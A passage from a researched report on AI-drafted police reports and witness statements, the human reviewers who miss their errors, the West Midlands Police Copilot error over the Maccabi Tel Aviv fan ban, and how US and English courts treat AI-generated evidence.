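The reports were also selected differently: in a randomised trial, chance decides who uses Draft One, whereas Axon took its reports from customers who had agreed to share their data, and those officers or their departments had chosen to use the product. Keen early users may be better writers than their colleagues, or may have saved Draft One for easy cases. To make the two groups comparable, Axon matched types of incident and left out very short and very long reports, but this can't correct for differences between the officers who wrote them.

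Axon also counted "very active" words, such as "run", that described suspects' actions, and found fewer than half as many in the Draft One reports. Axon suggests that milder wording may better protect the presumption of innocence. Sometimes it will, but a report should still include that a suspect ran if that is what happened.

### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), a study for the Open University, covers the first version of ADA, the tool that invented a woman of average height with brown hair. Hertfordshire police interview victims of domestic abuse by video call when the case isn't urgent. ADA transcribes the call and drafts an MG11 statement two or three minutes after it ends. The officer corrects the draft, and the victim reads and signs it.

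The researchers interviewed officers and other people involved in the project, including three officers who had used ADA. They also compared 14 ADA statements with eight that officers had written. The project was paused at the time, so the statements came from test interviews and closed cases.

| Average per statement | ADA | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.1 | 63.1 |
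| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Characters per word | 4.62 | 4.10 |
| Grammar errors | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Most of the ADA statements were based on different interviews than the officers' statements, so what the witnesses described could account for some of the gap. But for the two interviews that had both kinds of statement, ADA's were also harder to read, scoring 50 against the officers' 61 in one and 51 against 65 in the other.

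The reading-ease score depends on sentence length and syllables per word. ADA's shorter sentences should have put it about 8 points ahead, but it finished 10 points behind, so its longer words must have lowered its score by about 18. One draft used "insidious", which the officer knew the victim had not said. This matters more in a witness statement than in a police report, because the statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words and a barrister can ask the witness in court what "insidious" means.

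The two versions of an interview could also disagree about what happened, which was worse than the differences in vocabulary. In one disguised example, the officer wrote that a man became aggressive when his partner refused him money, and that he put his hands around her neck but "didn't squeeze". In ADA's version, he was angry because she had locked her phone, and he attempted to strangle her. In another incident, the officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of her hand during a 999 call, while ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call.

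Non-fatal strangulation is a specific offence in England and Wales, so the difference between hands on a neck and an attempt to strangle could affect the charge. Officers make mistakes too, so only the recording could show which version is correct. The officer's version also gave the exact date, while ADA's had only "a Sunday morning".

### The inventions in the error log

Officers kept a log of ADA's mistakes during the pilot. In one draft, ADA wrote that a man had "a known history of violence," which nobody had mentioned in the interview. In another, it dated a threat to about two weeks earlier, at around 18:00, though the witness had given no time. The name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav, appeared in a transcript.

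The most worrying entry involves a witness who had seen two people outside a house. ADA added that the area was quiet and residential, that the weather was clear and that nothing blocked the view, none of which was in the interview. English courts consider these conditions when deciding how far to trust an eyewitness, and a good police statement normally covers them, which is probably why a language model supplied them. Someone checking the draft might easily overlook such ordinary details, but they would make the identification look stronger than it was.

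The developers fixed many of the early faults, though some fixes introduced new problems. The evaluation reports that invented details became less common, but it gives no error rate because nobody compared a set number of statements with their recordings. Officers also said that ADA often left things out, put events in the wrong order, and included everyone the victim mentioned, such as a new partner who had nothing to do with the offence.

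### Eighteen minutes longer

Using ADA added an average of 18.5 minutes to each incident, according to the force's own data, but the extra time differed greatly between types of call. When a call led to an investigation, which is when a witness statement matters most, ADA added 54 minutes (6 to the call and 48 to the paperwork). When it didn't, ADA added 14 minutes (2 to the call and 12 to the paperwork). The average is much closer to the lower figure because few calls lead to an investigation.

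These numbers are much less reliable than Manchester's. The cases were few and not randomly assigned to ADA, and the officers were helping to develop the software while they used it. A longer call could even be a good sign if the officer was asking more questions. The evidence on productivity is inconclusive, according to the evaluation.

The officers' opinions of ADA varied with how well they wrote. One with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and found it easier to build a rapport with victims when not struggling to take notes. Others who already wrote good statements found it slower to repair ADA's version than to start from scratch, especially when the case had a complicated timeline. This suggests it would be more sensible to offer such a tool to the officers it helps. But some experienced officers gain the least from it, and several officers thought that only experienced colleagues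 should use it, since a new recruit might not notice what was missing.

The video calls themselves seem to have saved far more time than ADA could. Sending officers to an incident takes an average of 4 hours and 18 minutes of police time, and a video call takes 43 minutes. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the incidents are not equally serious, but faster typing could not plausibly save three and a half hours.

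### What newer models would change

All of these results concern old software. The Manchester officers used Draft One with GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, and the Hertfordshire study tested only version 1 of ADA. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected version 2 to be better, and it probably is. Current models are much less likely to invent a fact when the source doesn't contain one, and a short instruction to use the witness's own words would probably get rid of "insidious". The error log is a useful list of things to test for, but it isn't a fair description of what a good tool does now.

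Errors still occur, however. Draft One had been on the market for more than two years when it turned "no threats" into threats in the Australian officer's test.

It is harder to say whether a better model would save time. A model working from audio would still miss a bruise that nobody mentioned, and an officer who has to swear that a report is true would still have to read it. Data entry is more promising, if form-filling tools such as Axon's Form One become reliable enough. If a tool became accurate enough that officers could check a draft in two minutes, it might well deliver the saving that Axon advertises, but officers might start checking that quickly before the tool was accurate enough.

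Adams told the ACLU that no independent evaluation supports the claims companies are making to police departments. He led two of the main studies, so he isn't a neutral judge of the literature, but neither the Manchester trial nor the Hertfordshire evaluation contradicts him. The nearest thing to a favourable result comes from medicine, where a 2026 study cited by Adams found that AI tools that write up doctors' appointments had a real but small benefit, saving about 13 minutes, or 3%, of every eight hours of scheduled patients.

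None of this evidence shows how well an LLM would summarize 200 reports for an intelligence agency. The officer who corrects a Draft One report was at the scene, and the one who corrects an ADA statement has just spoken to the witness, so both can spot some mistakes from memory. Analysts usually can't, because they haven't met the sources.

The trials are even less relevant to link charts, because no reviewer in any of them had to decide whether two records referred to the same person or whether a phone call was enough to count two people as associates.

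## What human reviewers catch and miss

Police officers swear that their Draft One reports are accurate, witnesses sign their MG11s, and ODNI holds analysts accountable for work that AI helped to write. These safeguards depend on someone noticing errors in the text. In experiments, people often miss errors even when they have the knowledge and records to catch them.

### Automation bias and its relatives

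Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output, or to miss what it left out, when other evidence should have corrected it. In the fictional reports about Craig Doyle, an officer might arrest Doyle because the summary wrongly says he threatened Adam Reed, or never ask Reed about Doyle's attempt to calm things down because the summary didn't mention it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both forms of automation bias. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but that the aid might not be. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it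 about 65% of the time.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Jacques (2026) reports in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that, according to the police inspectorate HMICFRS, in policing this can mean seeking out evidence for a view the force already holds. Anchoring is the influence of whatever a person sees first, such as an opening price or a first draft. Both biases can occur without a machine. For example, a colleague's draft can anchor a reader.

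Suppose three officers review the sentence "Doyle and Porter later threatened Adam Reed". The first approves it without checking because the software has been right all month, which is automation bias. The second has thought for years that Doyle is violent and approves the sentence because it seems obviously true, which is confirmation bias. The third opens Reed's statement, notices an error, and changes the sentence to "Doyle was present and supported Porter's threat", which is still wrong because the officer has anchored on the draft.

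These biases need different remedies. Telling officers that AI makes mistakes might help the one who trusts the software, but not the one who distrusts Doyle. But it is often impossible to tell which bias influenced an officer, and a draft that agrees with the officer's suspicions can trigger all three.

### Why an omission is harder to catch

Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than additions because they leave nothing on the page to check. To find the line missing from the Doyle summary, an officer has to read the reports that the summary was supposed to replace.

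Checking a summary against three short reports takes a minute, but the time grows with the size of the file. If a summary of 200 reports contains 40 statements, each with a citation, an officer who spends a minute on each citation can check them all in 40 minutes. Checking for omissions requires reading all 200 reports, which takes almost 17 hours at five minutes per report.

Even an officer who attended the incident may not remember a fact the summary left out if that fact seemed unimportant at the time. A supervisor who receives only the summary has less to go on, and has no reason to ask for more if the account looks balanced and complete.

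### Doctors checking text from a language model

The most relevant recent experiments come from medicine, where doctors already use LLMs to draft messages and suggest diagnoses. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 practising primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated system that supplied AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and on average the doctors missed about two thirds of them. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

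A police supervisor does a similar task when reading a fluent draft of a report, comparing it with a record, and either editing it or sending it on. The study was small, though, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the message. That may have made them more careless than usual, or they may have been more careful because researchers were watching.

Training people in AI doesn't seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning,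 compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no added errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Doctors in the trial who had recently learned about the technology's limits still followed some of its mistakes. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that the training was useless. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice and doesn't show whether doctors would do better without AI.

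### Expertise, time and warnings

Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans. The radiologists also saw suggestions, some of them wrong, that they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
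|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right answer, but they still got most of those scans wrong. This fits the opinion of several Hertfordshire officers that only experienced colleagues should use ADA. However, experience may help less with a summary, because a radiologist can look at the scan itself, while a sergeant can't see what happened in the interview by rereading the statement.

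The best-known national-security experiment on how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

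If the same pattern holds in a police force, a one-hour introduction to a new tool could make some officers worse reviewers. But the participants were members of the public sorting pictures in a survey, and they took part before most people had used a modern LLM. The experiment is better evidence that trust doesn't rise steadily with knowledge than of how an analyst would treat a written assessment.

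*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) also gives some reason to worry about short training. Management consultants received a business problem with a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet pointed to the wrong answer unless the reader noticed details in the notes. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those also given an overview of how to use it. Current models would probably notice the details. But the consultants had the notes too, and many of them apparently stopped looking once they had a persuasive answer.

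More time seems to help reviewers catch errors. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that people were less likely to stay anchored to an AI system's wrong prediction when they had longer to decide. The time allowed differed by only seconds, and the task was much simpler than reviewing a case file. Still, a prosecutor with three hours to decide on a charge, or an officer at the end of a night shift, has less chance to form a judgment independent of the first draft. Because the tool is sold mainly as a way to save time, managers may also cut the time officers need for review.

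General warnings have not worked well. Skitka and colleagues told the students in their study that the aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had spent hours learning about AI. A specific warning, such as "check who said this, because two people in the recording have similar voices", would probably work better because it directs the reader to a place in the source.

None of these experiments tested police officers on case summaries or analysts on intelligence reports, so the exact percentages in the medical studies shouldn't be applied to police work. The broader finding that qualified people regularly miss errors they have the means to find does carry over. The closest police evidence is the blinded study in which experienced supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate but approved them at the same rate as the others.

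### The match that was never played

The most thoroughly investigated failure in Britain began with a search for information about football fans. The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police told the local safety advisory group, where the council, police and other bodies discuss event safety, that it would prefer no away fans to attend.

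The most detailed account of the intelligence is Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter that the then chief inspector of constabulary sent to the home secretary on 14 January. Inspectors had examined about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of the meetings. Cooke called the findings preliminary. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, followed on 22 February and drew on some confidential evidence.

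The police had good reason to be concerned about the match. In early September, they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". They still planned at first for Maccabi fans to come. They changed their minds after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

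Nobody recorded the call. The West Midlands officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said or how the officer had understood it. The force had therefore lost the source record for an important part of its case before AI was involved.

### From a briefing to a written report

On 7 October, the officer in charge of the operational plan briefed the safety group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in this briefing apart from a colleague's mistake about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. Two days later, the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The force's overall commander for the event replied on 10 October with a letter that contained inaccurate statements and gave an unbalanced account of who had done what in Amsterdam.

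On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised that no Maccabi fans should attend. The briefing didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but Cooke pointed out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend.

After strong public criticism, the group arranged to consider the matter afresh on 24 October, and its chair asked for a written report of the intelligence. The chair wanted information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The report contained much more detail than the oral briefings, and more errors. Cooke listed eight:

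| What the police report stated | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch response involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The report merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
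| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police said one flag was pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
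| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributed only one of the eight errors, the West Ham match, to AI. An interviewee from the force said it came from a search using Microsoft's Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Some of the other seven look like ordinary human mistakes. For instance, somebody may have heard a number about Paris and written it down as a number about Amsterdam.

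The Committee also found that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, though it didn't specify which, and that an AI search had supplied part of the letter of 10 October. Some AI-generated material was therefore probably in circulation before the group first advised the ban, even though the West Ham match appeared only in the later report.

The group gave its original advice eight days before it received the report with the invented match, so the false claims in that report couldn't have produced the advice. The advice also rested on intelligence about local tension and on fears of wider protests. The false claims could have helped to keep the ban in place, but it would be wrong to conclude from Computing's headline, *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*, that Copilot caused the ban.

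### Who could have stopped it

Several people could have caught the West Ham error. A member of staff ran the search, a senior officer prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The safety group then read it. Checking a list of West Ham's fixtures would have exposed the error in a minute or two.

The force also had a department for checking intelligence but didn't use it properly. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through that department, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force didn't validate everything it relied on.

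Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police made it. The list supports this, because all seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. One of them presented the victim in the canal incident as the attacker. If the police had only been careless, one would expect at least a few mistakes in the other direction.

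The police also selected facts with the same slant. According to the Committee, their evidence to the safety group focused on the danger from Maccabi fans and much less on the danger to those fans from local people. A reader who checked every claim about Amsterdam would have found the exaggerations but not this imbalance. The force also spoke to Dutch police about the fans, but apparently not to police in other countries where Maccabi had recently played.

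Automation bias may have contributed too, but neither inquiry measured it. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know what the staff member asked Copilot, what output it gave, and whether anyone would have checked the same claim from a colleague. Neither Cooke nor the Committee found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation.

The safety group was also a weak check. The Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, although reports of the events in Amsterdam were public. When the group asked for a longer justification, it gave people who had already made up their minds a chance to "further harden their evidence", in the Committee's words. It would have been better to ask them where each claim came from.

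### Six weeks of denials

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Committee on 1 December that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January he said the force didn't use AI and that an officer had found the match through Google. He also told inspectors that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. On 12 January he wrote to the Committee to admit that the match had come from Copilot.

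The Committee accepted that Guildford hadn't intentionally misled it, because others in the force knew about Copilot but hadn't told him before he gave evidence on 6 January. It still criticised Guildford, who has since retired, for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier.

The use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised, and such use is hard to prevent with rules for approved tools. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, but officers could ignore that rule too. Some may not realise they are using AI. Jacques quotes James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises public bodies, as warning that it has "crept under the radar" through search engines and browser plug-ins.

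Human summaries of the affair have also contained errors. Jacques wrote that Cooke had found the chief constable himself used AI to compile the false intelligence. Cooke's letter contains no such finding and attributes the report to another officer.

The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the member of staff took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The watchdog hasn't decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It is also investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

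The inspectorate's final report came out in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate asked chief constables to apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product or risk assessment that AI helped to produce. The inspectorate also asked the College of Policing to cover AI in its intelligence guidance. It said new guidance for safety groups should tell members to declare when they have used AI and always have a human verify its output.

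Declaring AI use would have helped in Birmingham, because readers would have known which claims to check first. A general requirement for human verification is less useful unless it also specifies what the reviewer must open and compare, since the West Midlands report already had human approval at every level.

### What is left after review

Suppose a force produces 1,000 summaries, 5% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 70% of those. The number that get through is

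1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.70) = 15.

Review removed 35 of the 50 faulty summaries, so it is well worth doing. But the other 15 were approved, each with a serious error, and the next reader may trust them more because of that approval.

A catch rate of 70% may be too high. In the HMCPSI and HMICFRS inspection, supervisors rejected at most about 65% of the police files they should have. Those files fell short of a general standard but didn't necessarily contain false statements, which are often harder to spot. If police reviewers did no better than the doctors in the patient-message experiment, who caught about a third of the errors, they would miss around 33 of the 50 faulty summaries.

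The errors that survive also differ from the ones that reviewers catch. Suppose that 30 of the 50 summaries contain an addition and 20 an omission, and that reviewers catch 90% of the additions but only 40% of the omissions. They still catch 35 in total:

(30 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.4) = 27 + 8 = 35.

Of the 15 remaining errors, which reached prosecutors, 12 were omissions and three were additions. A force that looked only at the errors its reviewers reported would think additions were its main problem.

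Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems. If the second reviewer caught 70% of whatever remained, only 4.5 faulty summaries would get through on average. But what remains is mostly omissions, and at the same catch rates as before the number is

(3 × 0.1) + (12 × 0.6) = 7.5.

The two reviewers miss many of the same things because they read the same summary in the same way. It would be better for the second reviewer to read the sources before the summary.

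More accurate software won't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, because people may check it less carefully. Suppose 5% of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of those, so 15 faulty summaries get through. If a new model cuts the error rate to 2%, but reviewers grow used to finding nothing and catch only 20%, 16 get through. There is some evidence that people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered pictures for particular objects missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

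Reading a summary differs from searching a picture, and a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 20% would be severe. In most realistic cases, a more accurate model would still leave fewer errors overall. But a police force can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors after upgrading the model.

### Safeguards that make people look

A tool could block an officer from approving a summary until they had opened the source behind each important sentence. For the West Ham match, the officer would have had to find a fixture list or match report, and none existed. But a tired officer can click through 40 links in a minute without reading them. Asking the officer to mark the words that support each sentence is slower but harder to fake.

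The tool could also help reviewers catch omissions by showing the passages that the summary doesn't cite. In the Doyle example, "He told Liam to leave it" would appear on a short list of uncited lines from Reed's statement. For a large file, the list would be too long to read in full, so the tool would have to put the passages most likely to be exculpatory first, and that ranking could also be wrong.

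The officer could also write something before seeing the draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this, as well as making people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did in an experiment where 199 people replaced ingredients in meals to make them healthier. People liked the measures less, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

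Before reading the draft, an officer could spend two minutes listing who did what, in what order, and anything that helps the suspect, and then compare the list with the draft. Writing a complete account would defeat the purpose of the tool. The list should work well for an officer who was there. An analyst would first have to read at least some of the file, perhaps a random sample of the reports. This method doesn't offer complete protection, because participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also committed to an answer first, and some still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

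Planted errors test whether reviewers are reading the summaries. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how many of the pictures they miss. Planting errors could also offset the rarity of real ones. If 1% of summaries contain a real error and a police force plants one in another 5%, reviewers will encounter an error in about one summary in 17 instead of one in 100.

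The planted errors need to resemble real ones. An absurd sentence would catch an officer who hadn't opened the draft, but not one who skims it and would accept a plausible false detail, such as clear weather or a well-lit street. A useful set would include a dropped "I think", two people swapped, and an omitted fact that helps the suspect. The software must also remove every planted error before anyone can submit the text, or the test could put a false statement into a case file.

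Axon offers planted mistakes as an optional check in Draft One, and some agencies have reportedly switched such checks off, probably because they annoy good officers as well as careless ones and slow down software bought to make reports faster. Draft One saved little or no time in Manchester even without such checks, so a department that uses them properly may lose time overall. A sensible compromise would be to check routine theft reports lightly and keep the strictest checks for summaries that could lead to an arrest, a charge or a guilty plea.

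## Whether courts and prosecutors can rely on the text

A report with an error that reviewers missed can help get someone arrested, charged or convicted. The law restricts what a jury may hear much more than what an officer may act on, and most cases never reach a jury.

### One sentence, four uses

The fictional summary about Craig Doyle contained the false claim that he and Liam Porter had threatened Adam Reed. Police and prosecutors could use that claim in four ways.

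| Use | Legal test | Who might compare it with Reed's statement |
|---|---|---|
| A lead | None in particular | The detective who follows it up |
| An arrest or a warrant | Probable cause in the US; for an arrest in England and Wales, reasonable grounds for suspicion | The officer, since a judge normally sees only the application |
| A charge or a guilty plea | For a charge, probable cause in the US; in England and Wales, a realistic prospect of conviction and the public interest | The prosecutor and the defence, if they have the statement |
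| Evidence at trial | The rules of evidence, then proof beyond reasonable doubt | Both sides' lawyers and Reed himself |

A detective can follow up a chatbot's suggestion, just as they can follow up an anonymous tip or a hunch. If they open Reed's statement, they will find the mistake. It would probably also come out at trial, because Reed would testify that Doyle never threatened him. The claim is most dangerous between the investigation and the trial, when people act on it without hearing from Reed.

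### Warrants and arrests

An American judge can issue a search warrant based on an officer's sworn application, which may include second-hand accounts. If the application contains a false statement, the defence can ask the court to exclude whatever the police found. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defence must show that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, rather than making an honest mistake, and that there was no probable cause without the false statement.

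The Supreme Court has also been forgiving about mistakes in records. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database wrongly showed an active warrant, and they found drugs and a gun. The Court allowed the evidence because the error resulted from isolated negligence.

Suppose American police search Doyle's home because of the false claim. If the officer read the summary carefully and missed the error, the evidence would probably be admissible. If the officer swore to the summary without opening Reed's statement, the defence could argue that this was reckless, especially if the department had warned officers that the software makes mistakes. A log of what the officer opened could settle the argument.

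In England and Wales, an arresting officer can rely on information from colleagues. A court would ask whether that information gave the officer reasonable grounds for suspicion, so an arrest based on a wrong summary can still be lawful. The more obvious it was that nobody had checked the summary, the harder the arrest would be to defend.

### What an American jury may hear

There doesn't yet seem to be a leading appellate ruling on AI-drafted police reports, so lawyers have to work from the existing rules. The first obstacle is that a police report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The Federal Rules of Evidence have an exception for public records, but in a criminal case it doesn't cover what police officers observed, so the prosecution normally has to call the officer to testify.

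The report can still influence the officer's testimony. A witness who has forgotten something may refresh their memory from a document, but must then testify from memory. The document doesn't become evidence just because the witness used it, and the defence can usually inspect it. The rule depends on people being able to tell a revived memory from something they have just read.

If the officer still can't remember, a second rule may let the prosecution read the report aloud. The officer must have made or adopted the report while the events were fresh, and it must accurately reflect what the officer knew. Signing an AI draft would probably count as adopting it. The defence could then ask how the officer knows the draft was accurate, and saying that they always check their drafts is a weak answer.

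The witnesses' statements in a summary are hearsay too, and putting them through a language model doesn't change that. The Sixth Amendment also gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, so if a witness made a statement to help police build a case, the prosecution generally can't use it as proof unless the defence has a chance to cross-examine that witness.

An expert can't easily get around this. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited when experts can pass on an absent analyst's statements to explain their own opinions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may even rely on such statements, and that most say no. An intelligence analyst who testified from an LLM's summary of 20 interviews could face the same objection to each interview.

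### Authentic, reliable and true

Authentication means showing that an item is what the person offering it says it is. The standard is low, requiring only enough evidence for a jury to reach that conclusion. A printout can be authenticated as a particular tool's summary even if everything in it is wrong.

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability. It lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", which sounds like a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism. Another rule lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate, but the certificate doesn't establish that the output is reliable.

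Reliability is governed mainly by Rule 702, which requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert who used an LLM to build a link chart would have to defend the LLM as well as the chart. For a phone with hundreds of thousands of messages, the prosecution might instead use the rule that allows summaries of records too long to examine in court. The messages themselves must be admissible, and the defense must be able to inspect them.

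The rules of evidence have a gap when the witness isn't an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents the argument of Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. The same statement from a neighbour would be hearsay, but the hearsay rule covers only statements by people.

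Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Some of those statements would still be admissible, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. The committee thinks the rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. That seems a better argument for excluding the output than for exempting it from the rule, since courts exclude hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Bellin's approach would also be useful for summaries, because prosecutors who couldn't use the LLM's version of what Reed said would have to call Reed as a witness.

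A separate change could give errors in witness statements more weight. At present, a witness's earlier, inconsistent statement can often be used only to cast doubt on their testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed admitting such statements by any testifying witness as evidence that they are true, and expected the change to take effect on 1 December 2026 if it got final approval. Suppose a woman testifies that a man made no threats, but her AI-drafted statement describes him making them. Under the proposed rule, the jury could treat the statement as evidence that he did. The prosecution would still have to show that the woman had made the statement, so it is important to keep the recording.

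### Proposed Rule 707

The committee tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. The first version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if a person would have needed to be an expert to give it. The output of basic scientific instruments was exempt.

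According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules covered sophisticated computer analysis. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

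On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead with the rule for now. It had written a new draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines. The draft requires advance notice and, normally, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances it accepts other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The committee planned to consult technologists and lawyers in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule was needed.

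Rule 707 is not law and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

Even if the rule took effect, it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary police report that an officer had signed. It covers only evidence that would otherwise need an expert, and a statement like "the driver told me he was doing 40" doesn't need one. The officer would also normally testify in person, so the evidence would be the testimony, not the AI's text. The rule wouldn't address the possibility that the officer's memory came from the draft.

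The rule would more likely apply to a link chart. According to the committee's note, it would cover a technician who types a question and prints the answer without knowing whether the system is reliable. An officer who told a jury that the software had put Doyle at the centre of a drug network would be in much the same position.

The note also lists what a judge should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Draft One would do badly on some of these, because its original draft isn't kept and the independent studies didn't compare its reports with recordings.

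### The presumption that computers work

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that the software worked, as EWI's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains. Until 2000, the prosecution had to prove from the start that the computer was working properly. Parliament dropped this requirement on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Commission for reasoning from breath-test devices, which are far simpler than most software.

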